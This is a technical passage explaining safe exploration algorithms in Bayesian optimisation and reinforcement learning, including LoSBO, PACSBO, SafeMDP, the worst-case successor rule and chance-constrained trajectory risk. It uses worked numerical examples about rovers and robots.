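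LoSBO requires less knowledge of the function than SafeOpt, since a norm bound implies a limit on how fast the function can change, but not vice versa. This limit, L, is also easier to interpret than a norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, and leave it to practitioners to judge in each case whether the assumptions hold.

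A wrong L invalidates LoSBO's safety guarantee, just as a wrong B invalidates SafeOpt's. Suppose the noise on the dial never exceeds 0.4 and the user again sets L = 1.5. A reading of 0.9 at setting 0.5 then gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.05 at setting 0.8, so the learner treats that setting as safe, although the function with norm 5.0 is −0.1 there.

The noise bound E needs similar care, because normal noise has no upper limit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the user sets E = 0.4, each reading has a 2.3% chance of being too high by more than E. Over 50 readings, the chance of at least one such error is 68%. The user can choose a larger E and accept a small chance of failure, δ. Only readings that are too high can break the proof, so for 50 readings and δ = 0.05, each error may exceed E with probability 0.001, which gives E = 3.09 × 0.2 = 0.62.

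In tests on the same kind of functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a performance of 90.9%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope bound L from the test functions themselves and added 10%, so the tests show how well LoSBO works with a valid bound but not whether a user could find one. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it could safely reach.

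### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep SafeOpt's use of the norm but estimate it during the run. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) show that the obvious estimate, the norm of the Gaussian process mean, approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so it is too optimistic. They train a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the history of this estimate and the density of the readings.

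PACSBO then checks the prediction against random functions that fit the readings up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of kernels. The readings determine some of the weights, and PACSBO draws the rest at random from a range the user chooses. The prediction must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin that accounts for their finite number. If it is too low, the algorithm generates more functions and, if necessary, raises the prediction by a safety factor.

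The accompanying theorem gives a probability that the estimate is at least the true norm, but it covers only the error from averaging a finite number of random functions. The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of these functions. If that is false, generating more functions makes the estimate more precise without making it valid. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, the readings are few and the range of weights is too narrow. They leave a proof of safety to future work.

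On a test function with norm 2, SafeOpt explored more slowly than PACSBO when B was 10 and took unsafe actions when B was 0.4. PACSBO stayed safe even with a very narrow range of weights, but according to the PACSBO paper, the theoretical bound then means little because the neural network may supply the estimate on its own. PACSBO also tuned two controller parameters for a real Furuta pendulum (a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm) without a failure in 15 samples.

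The successor to PACSBO, from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), has a safety theorem. Like PACSBO, it generates random functions that fit the readings, but it sorts them by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. With 1,000 functions and the paper's settings, it can discard about 78. The neural network can only make B larger, and the proof does not depend on the network.

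In place of a known norm bound, the theorem assumes that the true norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the simulated norms. With confidence at least 1 − κ, every action in the run is then safe with probability at least

(1 − γ)(1 − δ),

where γ is the allowed probability that B is too small, δ covers the noise as before, and κ allows for an unrepresentative sample of random functions. Tokmak and colleagues use γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01, which gives 89.1% safety at 99% confidence. This is the same arithmetic as p(1 − δ) with p = 0.9. The estimated norm therefore adds two probabilities to the guarantee, and γ accounts for most of the permitted risk.

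These probabilities depend on the user's choice of random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that they are essentially in a Bayesian setting, because choosing how to generate the functions imposes a prior on the real function. The guaranteed probability is therefore an average over functions like the simulated ones.

The step from one iteration to the whole run also looks weak. The proof uses the smallest estimate so far as the current B, so a single estimate that is too low affects the rest of the run. If each estimate had an independent 10% chance of being too low, the smallest of 30 would be too low with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%. Real estimates share data and are far from independent, so the actual probability may be much lower, but the proof still has to rule out this accumulation of risk. Its stopping-time argument relies on a bound that holds at an iteration fixed in advance,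 not at the first iteration where the estimate fails. Dividing γ among the iterations would fix this, giving each of 30 iterations γ = 0.0033, but it would require more random functions and a more cautious B.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in only two cases. However, the algorithm chose test points uniformly from the whole domain, whereas a safe learner can sample only the part it has certified as safe. The functions were also sums of kernels, like the random functions used for the estimate, so the test favoured the assumption.

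The full algorithm adds separate norm estimates for small regions around the readings to avoid being too cautious where the function is smooth. It stayed safe and improved the reward in six simulated control tasks, while SafeOpt with a small norm bound often violated the threshold, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander. It also tuned a real Furuta pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. These results support the method on such tasks but do not establish the 89.1%.

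### Recording and checking the assumptions

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) state that their confidence event depends on the kernel, its calibration, the norm and the noise. In experiments on an electric motor, they report violations of a soft performance threshold separately from violations of a hard limit on the motor's signals. A safety record should make the same distinction, because a failed assumption may only reduce performance or may destroy the machine.

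For each assumption, the record should also give the source of the value and the evidence that would contradict it.

| Assumption | What to record | Evidence against it | Why a violation may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and length scale | the reason for the choice, and any change during the run | new readings fall outside their predicted ranges too often | the function may behave differently beyond the safe set |
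| Norm bound B | the kernel it refers to, and the argument for the number | every function that fits the readings within the noise has a norm above B | readings can show that the norm is large, but not that it is small |
| Lipschitz constant L | the physical law or simulation, the range it covers, and the added margin | two readings differ by more than L·d(x, x′) + 2E | the steepest part may lie beyond the safe set |
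| Noise bound, R or E | the sensor specification, repeated readings and operating conditions | repeated readings at one action differ by more than 2E, or their variance is clearly above R² | large errors may be rare, or noise may grow at untested actions |
| Random functions for a norm estimate | the number of terms, the range of weights, γ and κ | new data require a norm well above the earlier estimate | the real function may differ from the simulated ones only where the learner has no data |

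The danger is greatest near the edge of the safe set, because in control problems the function often changes fastest there. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant at each step. The system settles if the constant is 0.9999 and diverges if it is 1.0001, so data from the stable side can look smooth up to the point of failure.

A safe action can produce a reading below the threshold h even when every assumption holds. With noise of up to E, an action exactly at the threshold is safe but can give a reading as low as h − E. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest doubling the noise bound in LoSBO if false alarms would be disruptive, for example because they trigger an emergency stop. If E is a valid bound, only a reading below h − E proves that the action was unsafe.

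The dial readings at settings 0 and 0.5 pass both the norm check and the slope check. The first sign of trouble comes at setting 0.8, where a single reading of −0.1, with E = 0.4, would prove neither that the setting is unsafe nor that L is wrong. Ten readings with a standard deviation of 0.2 that averaged −0.1 would be strong evidence against L = 1.5, but the learner would have to take the unsafe action ten times to collect them.

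## Moving to an MDP without accepting random failures

A learner in an MDP has to travel between states, and random transitions can take it to a state it did not choose. A designer can still keep δ as the only failure probability in the guarantee, either by working with deterministic transitions or by following the worst-case successor rule, which permits an action only if every next state with nonzero probability is safe.

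### Safe, reachable and returnable states

SafeMDP, the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues ran on their Mars rover, relies on deterministic transitions. It extends SafeOpt to an MDP with finitely many states and a known transition function T, where taking action a in state s leads to state T(s, a). Only the safety function f is unknown. The threshold h and the Lipschitz constant L mean the same as in SafeOpt.

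Suppose the learner already knows f on a set S of safe states, up to an error of τ. Three operations determine which states it may add:

Safe(S) = S ∪ { s : f(s′) − τ − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }

Reach(S) = S ∪ { s : s = T(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a }

Return(W, S) = S ∪ { s in W : T(s, a) is in S for some action a }

Safe(S) contains the states the learner can classify as safe from what it knows about S. Reach(S) contains the states one move away from S. Return(W, S) contains the states in W from which one move leads back to S. Applying Return repeatedly until nothing changes gives all states with a way back through W, however long. A new state must meet all three conditions, with W = Safe(S) so that the way back is also safe. Repeating the whole expansion from the initial safe set S₀ gives the largest region any algorithm could certify at accuracy τ without visiting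 an unsafe state.

The rover's safety depends on its move as well as its square. Turchetta and colleagues therefore insert an artificial state for each action between one square and the next, so that each move has its own safety value (the height lost, in metres). Driving down three metres into a crater has a value of +3, so the move passes the safety and reachability tests. Climbing out has a value of −3, far below the threshold of −0.47, so only the returnability test keeps the rover from entering the crater.

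During a run the learner does not know f, so SafeMDP uses the lower confidence bound ℓ_t in its place. It keeps a set S_t of every state that the bounds certify as safe. It also keeps a smaller set Ŝ_t of the states in S_t that the rover can reach in one move from the previous set Ŝ_{t−1} and from which it can return to Ŝ_{t−1} through S_t. Among the states in Ŝ_t where a high reading could enlarge the safe set, SafeMDP chooses the one with the widest confidence interval. The rover drives there along the shortest safe path, takes a reading and updates the bounds.

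A safe path to the chosen state always exists. By assumption, any two states in S₀ have a safe path between them. Each new state in Ŝ_t is one move from the old set and has a safe path back to it, so the rover can travel between any two states by returning to the old set, crossing it and moving out to the destination. The certified set never shrinks in the theoretical version, so these paths stay certified after later readings.

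### One δ for the whole trajectory

The main theorem uses SafeOpt's assumptions about the noise and the norm of f, and SafeOpt's formula for the width of the intervals. It also assumes that f is L-Lipschitz and that S₀ is safe and connected. Under these assumptions, it guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the learner's trajectory is safe.

The proof adds only one step to the bandit argument. Before each drive, the rover plans a path that stays within S_t. Transitions are deterministic and known, so it visits exactly the states it planned to visit. If the confidence event holds, all of these states are safe, for the same reason that every action in SafeOpt's safe set is. The probability of visiting any unsafe state is therefore at most δ. The rover typically makes many more moves than measurements, but the safety of every move depends on the same confidence event,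 so δ still bounds the failure probability for all the moves together.

The theorem does not cover random transitions. If each move had a 1% chance of slipping, the chance of at least one slip in 500 moves would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

The theorem also guarantees that exploration finishes. With probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of measurements the certified set contains everything that a learner could certify at accuracy τ, and nothing that perfect knowledge of f would exclude. The bound on the number of measurements t comes from the condition

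t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C·N/τ²,

where β_t is the square of the confidence multiplier, γ_t is the most information that t readings could carry about f, N is the number of states certifiable with perfect knowledge, and C depends on the noise. Halving the error τ makes the right-hand side four times larger.

### What the rover test showed

The map for the rover test covered 120 by 70 metres, divided into 8,400 squares. The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the map had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without making an unsafe move.

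The comparison methods show what each part of the algorithm contributes. Without the returnability test, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. With the returnability test but no safety test, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move. A version that always measured the most uncertain safe move, even if the reading could not enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

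In place of the theorem's growing β_t, Turchetta and colleagues used a constant value of 2, in line with their aim of safety per iteration. The intervals therefore extend √2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A normal variable lies more than √2 standard deviations below its mean with probability

Φ(−√2) = 7.9%.

If the Gaussian process is right, a move that only just qualifies therefore has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe. Moves well inside the safe region have a much lower risk, which may help explain how the rover got through the test. If it had made 525 borderline moves with independent risks, its chance of surviving would have been almost zero. Without knowing how the failures depend on one another, keeping the total risk of 525 borderline moves to at most 5% would require a margin of 3.73 standard deviations, or β = 13.9. The theorem's formula gives a far larger β.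 With δ = 0.05, the formula's factor 300 ln³(t/δ) is already about 8,000 at the first measurement.

The rover experiment also used the current intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones or extending them with the Lipschitz constant. A new reading could therefore remove a square from the safe set and cut off the rover's path home, so the argument that a safe path always exists no longer applied. Turchetta and colleagues also report that they had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. The test is evidence that the algorithm can work on one map with a well-chosen kernel, but it does not test the theorem's 1 − δ probability.

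*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, a successor to SafeMDP that has the same type of guarantee for deterministic transitions but measures only what it needs to reach a given goal. On maps of 16 Martian sites, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first path. The experiments again used a constant, β = 3. Under the paper's definition of the intervals, this means 3 standard deviations, but its theorem gives a formula for the square root of β, which would mean √3 standard deviations. One tail of a normal distribution holds 0.13% of the probability beyond 3 standard deviations and 4.2% beyond √3.

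### Learning transitions that are deterministic but unknown

SafeMDP would be of little use to a robot that does not know where its actions lead. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) assume that transitions are unknown but deterministic, and that similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states, with known Lipschitz constants. A state counts as safe if the robot can certainly return from it to the initial safe set.

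Suppose the states lie on a line, and one action has taken the learner from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.1. The learner is also given that two outcomes of this action can differ by at most 1.2 times the distance between their starting states. If it takes the action at 0.5, the outcome must be within 0.6 of both 1 and 2.1, so it lies between 1.5 and 1.6. If all states in that range are safe, the learner can take the action at 0.5 without having tried it there.

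This guarantee has no failure probability δ. The learner observes each transition exactly, so an unlucky series of readings cannot mislead it. Safety depends only on whether the Lipschitz constants are large enough. As with LoSBO, the guarantee no longer holds if a constant is too small.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes the general form of this reasoning. For each state and action, the learner has a transition set containing every next state its model allows. The paper calls the model well calibrated if each transition set contains the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the constraint, and every state in each pair's transition set also has an action in the zone.

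If the model is well calibrated, a learner that starts in a feasible zone and takes only the actions the zone permits never violates the constraint. Calibration ensures that the true next state is in the transition set. Every state in that set is safe and has a permitted action, so the same argument applies at the next step. Calibration serves the same purpose here as the confidence event in SafeOpt. If a designer builds the transition sets from noisy data so that all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, the entire run is safe with at least that probability.

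Smaller transition sets allow a larger feasible zone, and a larger zone lets the learner collect more data, which can shrink the transition sets further. Yang and colleagues prove that in a finite problem this process reaches an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve. The final zone may still be smaller than the one a learner with perfect knowledge could use. They also prove that a zone can grow only if data from inside it shrink some transition set outside it, so the learner needs an assumption such as Lipschitz continuity.

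The environment in the analysis is deterministic, so a transition set represents only the learner's uncertainty. Once the learner has tried an action in a state, it can reduce the transition set for that pair to the single next state it observed. It can't do this if transitions are random, because one observation shows that a next state is possible but doesn't rule out others. A calibrated transition set then has to contain every next state that could occur by chance.

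### The worst-case successor rule

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, apply the worst-case successor rule in an MDP with random transitions and unknown transition probabilities. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. A transition from s to s′ under action a has an unknown cost c(s, a, s′), which must not exceed a known limit c̄ at any step. The learner observes the cost with noise. (A low cost is safe here, whereas a high safety value is safe in SafeOpt.)

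Shi and colleagues define unsafe actions and states through the worst possible outcome:

- An action a is unsafe in state s if the largest cost c(s, a, s′) over all possible next states s′ exceeds c̄.
- A state s is unsafe if every action in it is unsafe.

A next state is possible if its probability is above zero. If the cost limit is 0.8, an action with a 99.9% chance of a cost of 0.2 and a 0.1% chance of a cost of 0.9 is therefore unsafe.

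These definitions look only one step ahead. An action may keep within the limit now but lead to a state from which a violation two steps later is unavoidable. The algorithm, LSVI-NEW, therefore works backwards from the end of the episode. At each earlier step it permits an action only if two conditions hold:

1. The upper confidence bound on the cost is at most c̄ for every possible next state.
2. Every possible next state is in the safe set that the algorithm has already computed for the following step.

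A state belongs to the safe set for its step if it has at least one permitted action. Shi and colleagues call the safe states and their permitted actions a safe subgraph, and a learner that stays inside it cannot reach a state without a permitted action.

Suppose a robot starts an episode with a choice between a fast and a slow action. The slow action always leads to state u, from which the robot can continue safely. The fast action leads to u with probability 0.99 and to v with probability 0.01. The only action in v leads to a crash with probability 0.01. Working backwards, the algorithm removes v, because its only action could cause a crash, and then removes the fast action, because it could lead to v. The robot has to take the slow action, although the fast one would lead to a crash in only one episode in 10,000.

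Under the safety theorem, LSVI-NEW meets the limit at every step of every episode with probability at least 1 − p. This p, commonly written δ, covers the chance that noisy readings mislead the learner about the costs. If the confidence bounds hold, every possible transition meets the limit, so no second failure probability is needed. The two conditions use only the list of possible next states, not their probabilities, so an error in the estimated probabilities can reduce the reward but cannot cause a violation.

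The learner also needs a known safe policy for the first episode. Shi and colleagues assume that it has one and knows the costs of transitions along it. They also assume that costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features of (s, a, s′), which lets the learner estimate the cost of transitions it has never made.

### Why the learner must know which next states are possible

LSVI-NEW requires the set of possible next states for every state and action in advance, but not the transition probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret without these sets. Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with the best safe policy, and it is sublinear if the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

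Their argument covers both ways the learner can get the set of possible next states wrong. If the learner includes an unsafe next state that cannot follow an action, it never tries that action. If that action was the best one, the learner loses reward in every episode. If the learner leaves out an unsafe next state that can occur, it will take the action and may violate the limit.

Two environments that look alike illustrate the difficulty. In both, a familiar action earns 0.5 per episode and a new action earns 1. The new action is always safe in the first environment, but in the second it causes a violation with probability 0.001. A learner can tell them apart only by trying the new action. If it allows itself a 5% chance of any violation, it can try the new action at most 51 times, since 1 − 0.999⁵¹ = 5.0%. If it sees no violation, it has learned almost nothing, because it would see none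 with 95% probability even in the second environment. It then has to go back to the familiar action, and if it was in the first environment, it earns 0.5 less than it could have in each remaining episode.

More data does not solve this problem, because the trials needed to rule out the violation would themselves break the guarantee. The knowledge has to come from another source, such as an engineer who knows from a wheel's design that it can slip by at most one square, or that a valve has only two positions. A list of the next states observed so far is not enough, because it may lack the rare ones that matter.

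An agent that knows every possible next state still can't guarantee safety if an unsafe state is always among them. Shi and colleagues give the example of linear MDPs, a popular model in which the probability of each next state s′ is a weighted sum of unknown functions of s′, with weights that depend on the current state and action. They describe these models as ergodic, meaning that every state can eventually be reached from every other, and conclude that no algorithm can avoid unsafe states.

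This happens, for example, if each next-state distribution is a mixture of two fixed distributions, one harmless and one with a 10% chance of a crash. If every action puts a weight of at least 1% on the harmful distribution, every move has at least a 0.1% chance of a crash. Over 500 moves, the chance of a crash is at least 39%, whatever policy the learner uses. Other linear MDPs can have actions that carry no risk, because any finite MDP is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. The conclusion therefore applies only to ergodic linear MDPs. Shi and colleagues use a different model, the linear mixture MDP, in which some transitions can be impossible.

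Random transitions also slow learning when the rule can be met. The regret bound for LSVI-NEW grows with the square root of the number of episodes and is inversely proportional to a safety margin Δ. This margin is the limit c̄ minus the highest cost along the known safe policy, minus an allowance for how much the cost can differ between possible next states of the same action. If the limit is 0.8, the highest cost along the safe policy is 0.5 and the allowance is 0.1, then Δ is 0.2. Raising the allowance to 0.25 reduces Δ to 0.05 and makes the bound four times larger. A lower bound in the same paper shows that a small margin adds some regret for any safe algorithm. The upper bound also assumes, among other things, that small changes in an action have only small effects on rewards and later transitions.

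### Finding a way back on slippery ground

SafeMDP requires the robot to have a way back to the safe set. With random transitions, a single planned path back is not enough, because any move may take the robot off that path. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts SafeMDP's tests to this case. The robot knows the transition probabilities but must learn the safety function, using a Gaussian process. It must start in a set of states where it always has an action that is certain to keep it safe.

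In the version for finite state spaces, the return test starts from the current safe set S and a larger set I of states that the confidence bounds certify as safe. A state in I passes the first round if some action gives the robot a chance of moving towards S, with no chance of leaving I:

P(next state is closer to S) > 0 and P(next state is in I) = 1.

Here "closer" means that the next state is in S or has already passed. The algorithm then replaces I with the set of states that passed and repeats the test until no more states drop out.

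The repetition is necessary because a state can look returnable until its neighbours turn out not to be. Suppose A is the robot's home and the confidence bounds certify B, C and D as safe, but D is a pit with no way out.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| B | fast | A (90%), C (10%) |
| B | slow | A (50%), B (50%) |
| C | the only action | B (90%), D (10%) |
| D | none that leaves | D |

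The first round removes D, because the robot has no chance of getting home from there. The second removes C, because its only action could now lead out of the set. In B, the fast action could lead to C, but the slow action keeps the robot in A or B, so B stays in the set. The robot may need several attempts to get home from B, but the chance that it is still there after ten slow moves is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and this chance approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. The robot therefore returns with probability one, although no fixed number of moves guarantees it.

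The arrival test applies the same principle to exploration. The robot may aim for a new state only if some action taken from the safe set can reach it and every other state where that action might end has passed the return test. A planner therefore has to check actions as well as states. In the example, B is in the final set, but the robot is not allowed to take the fast action there.

These tests keep transition randomness out of the failure probability, which then covers only the chance that the confidence bounds on the safety function are wrong, as in SafeMDP. Shinde and colleagues refer to the multiplier in the SafeMDP theorem to account for this chance, but like others, they consider a fixed multiplier sufficient in practice.

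### A different criterion for Gaussian noise

Shinde and colleagues also extend their method to continuous states, with Gaussian noise in each transition. This noise gives every region of the space some probability of being reached, so no action is certain to keep the robot within a limited safe set. The worst-case successor rule would therefore forbid every move unless the whole space were safe.

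The continuous version therefore uses another criterion. It treats the safety cost at the robot's random landing point as a single random quantity, whose spread comes both from the noise in the transition and from the robot's uncertainty about the safety function. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of this quantity, approximates its distribution as Gaussian, and permits the move if

mean + β × standard deviation ≤ limit.

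It also drops the return test, so the robot may get stuck.

This criterion can permit moves that sometimes end at unsafe points. Suppose the robot knows the safety costs exactly, and a move ends at a cost of 0 with probability 99.5% and at a cost of 10 with probability 0.5%. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.71. With a limit of 4, the criterion would permit the move even for β = 5, since 0.05 + 5 × 0.71 = 3.6. The robot would exceed the limit in one move out of 200 on average, and over 300 moves it would do so at least once with probability 78%. An actual Gaussian process would smooth out the sharp contrast between these costs, but the example shows that a mean and a standard deviation do not determine the probability of rare bad outcomes.

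Shinde and colleagues compared their methods with a version of GoOSE that re-plans if it predicts that its next intended state is unsafe. In the grid test, the robot had only a 35% chance of making the move it intended, and otherwise ended on one of two neighbouring squares. The continuous test used Gaussian noise. In the object test, a simulated robot arm had to push past bottle-like objects of unknown weight without tipping them too far. In some versions, the robot lowered β whenever it could not find a new target, down to a minimum of 1.45.

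| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | modified GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | modified GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, fixed β | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% |
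| Objects, 55 trials | modified GoOSE, falling β | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling β, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling β, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

The grid test is the only one in which the method requires containment with probability one, and it had no violations. With 80 trials, however, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still 3.7% per trial, and all the trials used the same eight maps. In the continuous test, 29 of the 425 runs with a fixed β violated the limit. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings. Better settings might prevent many of them, but the criterion itself allows some risk. At the minimum β of 1.45, a move that barely qualifies has a 7.4% chance of exceeding the limit even if the Gaussian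 approximation is exact.

The transition probabilities in the object test were unknown, so the robot used a Gaussian with an assumed variance in place of the physics of contact. A larger variance made the robot more cautious. The result is encouraging for robotics, but a theorem that assumes known transition probabilities does not cover it.

### When the rule forbids every useful action

The worst-case successor rule is practical when random deviations are bounded and there is room for them. If a rover can slip at most one square sideways, it can drive safely along the middle of a corridor three squares wide. If it can slip two squares, the corridor has to be five squares wide. On a ridge one square wide with a steep drop on either side, the rule forbids every move forward.

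The rule forbids crossing the ridge whether slips are common or extremely rare. For a crossing of ten moves, the chance of falling is 9.6% if each move has a 1% chance of a slip, and 0.001% if that chance is one in a million. An operator might accept the smaller risk to reach the far side, but the rule provides no way to specify this.

Very unlikely next states could be left out of the transition sets, but a real robot may still reach them. Shinde and colleagues did something similar in their continuous simulations, cutting off the noise at three standard deviations in each of the two directions. This is harmless in a simulator because the simulated robot never moves outside these limits. If a real robot had Gaussian noise without the cut-off, 0.54% of its moves would end outside them, and the chance of at least one such move in 300 would be 80%.

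The designer can choose a much smaller cut-off, but the guarantee must still account for the discarded probability. If the omitted next states have a total probability of at most one in a million per move, the chance that any of them occurs in a 500-move episode is at most 0.05%. Even if the confidence event holds, the designer can promise only a trajectory risk of at most ε = 0.05%, not zero.

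## Computing the risk of a trajectory when transition probabilities are known

A designer who accepts a small trajectory risk ε, instead of forbidding every possible accident, must be able to calculate a policy's risk. The calculation is simplest when the transition probabilities are known exactly, because every remaining failure is then due to chance. If the probabilities are estimated, the calculation needs an extra margin for error.

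Suppose a robot has to walk 20 steps along a corridor beside a drop. At each step it has a 2% chance of slipping over the edge, independently of the other steps. Each step is therefore 98% safe, but the robot's chance of reaching the end is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 66.8%, so it falls on about 33.2% of its attempts.

### Limits on a trajectory, a step and an average

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory violates safety at any step. For an episode with steps 0 to H, it requires

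P( s_h is unsafe for some h from 0 to H ) ≤ ε.

Space missions use requirements of this kind. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that the operators of two Mars rovers decided whether to correct the course before entry by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

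A per-step constraint, the counterpart of the step-wise criterion for bandits, requires P(s_h is unsafe) ≤ ε for each h separately. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that such constraints are popular for tasks with no fixed end, because under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero. For tasks of fixed length, they argue that a limit on the risk over the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful.

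How much risk a per-step constraint permits depends on what happens after a fall. If the robot stays at the bottom of the drop, it is in an unsafe state at every later step, so the probability of being unsafe at step 20 is 33.2%, the same as the joint risk. If someone puts the robot back on the path after each fall, the probability is 2% at every step, but the robot still falls at least once on about a third of its crossings. A claim of "98% safe per step" should therefore specify whether the 2% is the chance of a new fall or the chance of being in an unsafe state.

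The third common type limits the expected cumulative cost. Each step has a safety cost, and the expected sum of these costs over an episode must stay below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward.

An expected cost does not determine a failure probability. Suppose the cost is the number of steps a robot spends in a hot zone, and compare two policies:

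| Policy | Expected steps in the zone | Chance of entering the zone | Chance of more than 5 steps there |
|---|---|---|---|
| enters in 40% of episodes and leaves after 1 step | 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| enters in 2% of episodes and stays for 20 steps | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

A limit on the expected cost cannot distinguish these policies. If any contact with the zone destroys the robot, the policy with brief visits is 20 times as dangerous. If the robot can withstand five steps of heat, only the policy with long visits is dangerous. Lu and Yi limit the probability of exceeding a cost budget because the average cost can be low even when rare trajectories have very high costs.

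### Splitting the risk over the steps

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, is the simplest way to bound a trajectory's risk. It says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let I_h be 1 if the state at step h is unsafe and 0 otherwise. A trajectory violates safety exactly when the sum of the I_h is at least 1, so

P(violation) ≤ E[ Σ I_h ] = Σ P(s_h is unsafe).

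If the sum on the right is at most ε, the policy meets the joint chance constraint. Ono and colleagues therefore replace the joint constraint with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues classify this limit as a conservative approximation, because it rules out every policy that violates the joint constraint and some that meet it.

In the corridor, the union bound gives 20 × 2% = 40%, while the true risk is 33.2%. The bound is higher because it counts a crossing with two slips twice. But it holds even when the slips are not independent. If they were perfectly dependent, like the failures of machine A, the true risk would be 2%, and 40% would still be a valid bound.

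A designer can also use the bound in reverse, starting from an acceptable ε and dividing it among the steps. For a total risk of 1% over 20 steps, each step may have a slip probability of 0.05%. If slips are independent, the true risk is then 0.995%, so the bound is only slightly above it. Ono and colleagues cite a result that this gap is of order ε² for independent failures. The shares don't have to be equal. If only four of the 20 steps run beside the drop, each of those can have 0.25%. Tech Briefs, describing Ono and Kuwata's method for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls this division risk allocation.

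Counting a single failure many times can make the calculation misleading. If the robot stays at the bottom after a fall, its expected number of unsafe steps is 3.7, which gives a useless bound of 370%. The 40% comes from counting slips rather than steps spent at the bottom. Discounting, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to give later costs less weight, can also distort the result. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a fall at step 20 counts as only 0.12 of a fall, so a discounted limit of 1% would permit an 8.2% chance of falling at that step.

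Ono and colleagues measured how conservative the union bound is on a path-planning problem with 50 time steps, random disturbances and several obstacles. They computed a policy for each of three risk limits and simulated each one 10,000 times.

| Risk limit | Failures in simulation | Union bound for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

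Apart from sampling error, the last two columns differ because of the union bound. The policies also leave some of the permitted risk unused, which Ono and colleagues attribute to the problem's non-convexity and their solver's tolerance. The 0.06% in the last row represents about six failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.13%. The simulation alone therefore could not show that this policy meets the 0.1% limit, but the union bound does if the model is right.

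### The exact backward recursion

With a finite number of states, the exact risk is not much harder to compute than the bound. Let r_h(s) be the probability that a policy π violates safety at step h or later, given that it is in state s at step h. Then r_h(s) = 1 for every unsafe state, and r_H(s) = 0 for every safe state at the final step H. For a safe state at any earlier step,

r_h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π_h(s)) · r_{h+1}(s′),

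where the sum is over the possible next states s′. The calculation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards. Schmid and colleagues (2023) give the same recursion for the probability of staying safe, which is 1 − r.

Here is the recursion for the last three steps of the corridor, where r is 1 at the bottom of the drop:

- With one step left, the risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.
- With two steps left, it is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396.
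- With three steps left, it is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0396 = 0.058808.

The result equals 1 − 0.98³, while the union bound for three steps is 0.06. Another 17 rounds give the 33.2% for the full corridor. A single power of 0.98 is enough for this corridor, but the recursion also works if the chance of slipping changes along the path or the policy's actions depend on the robot's position.

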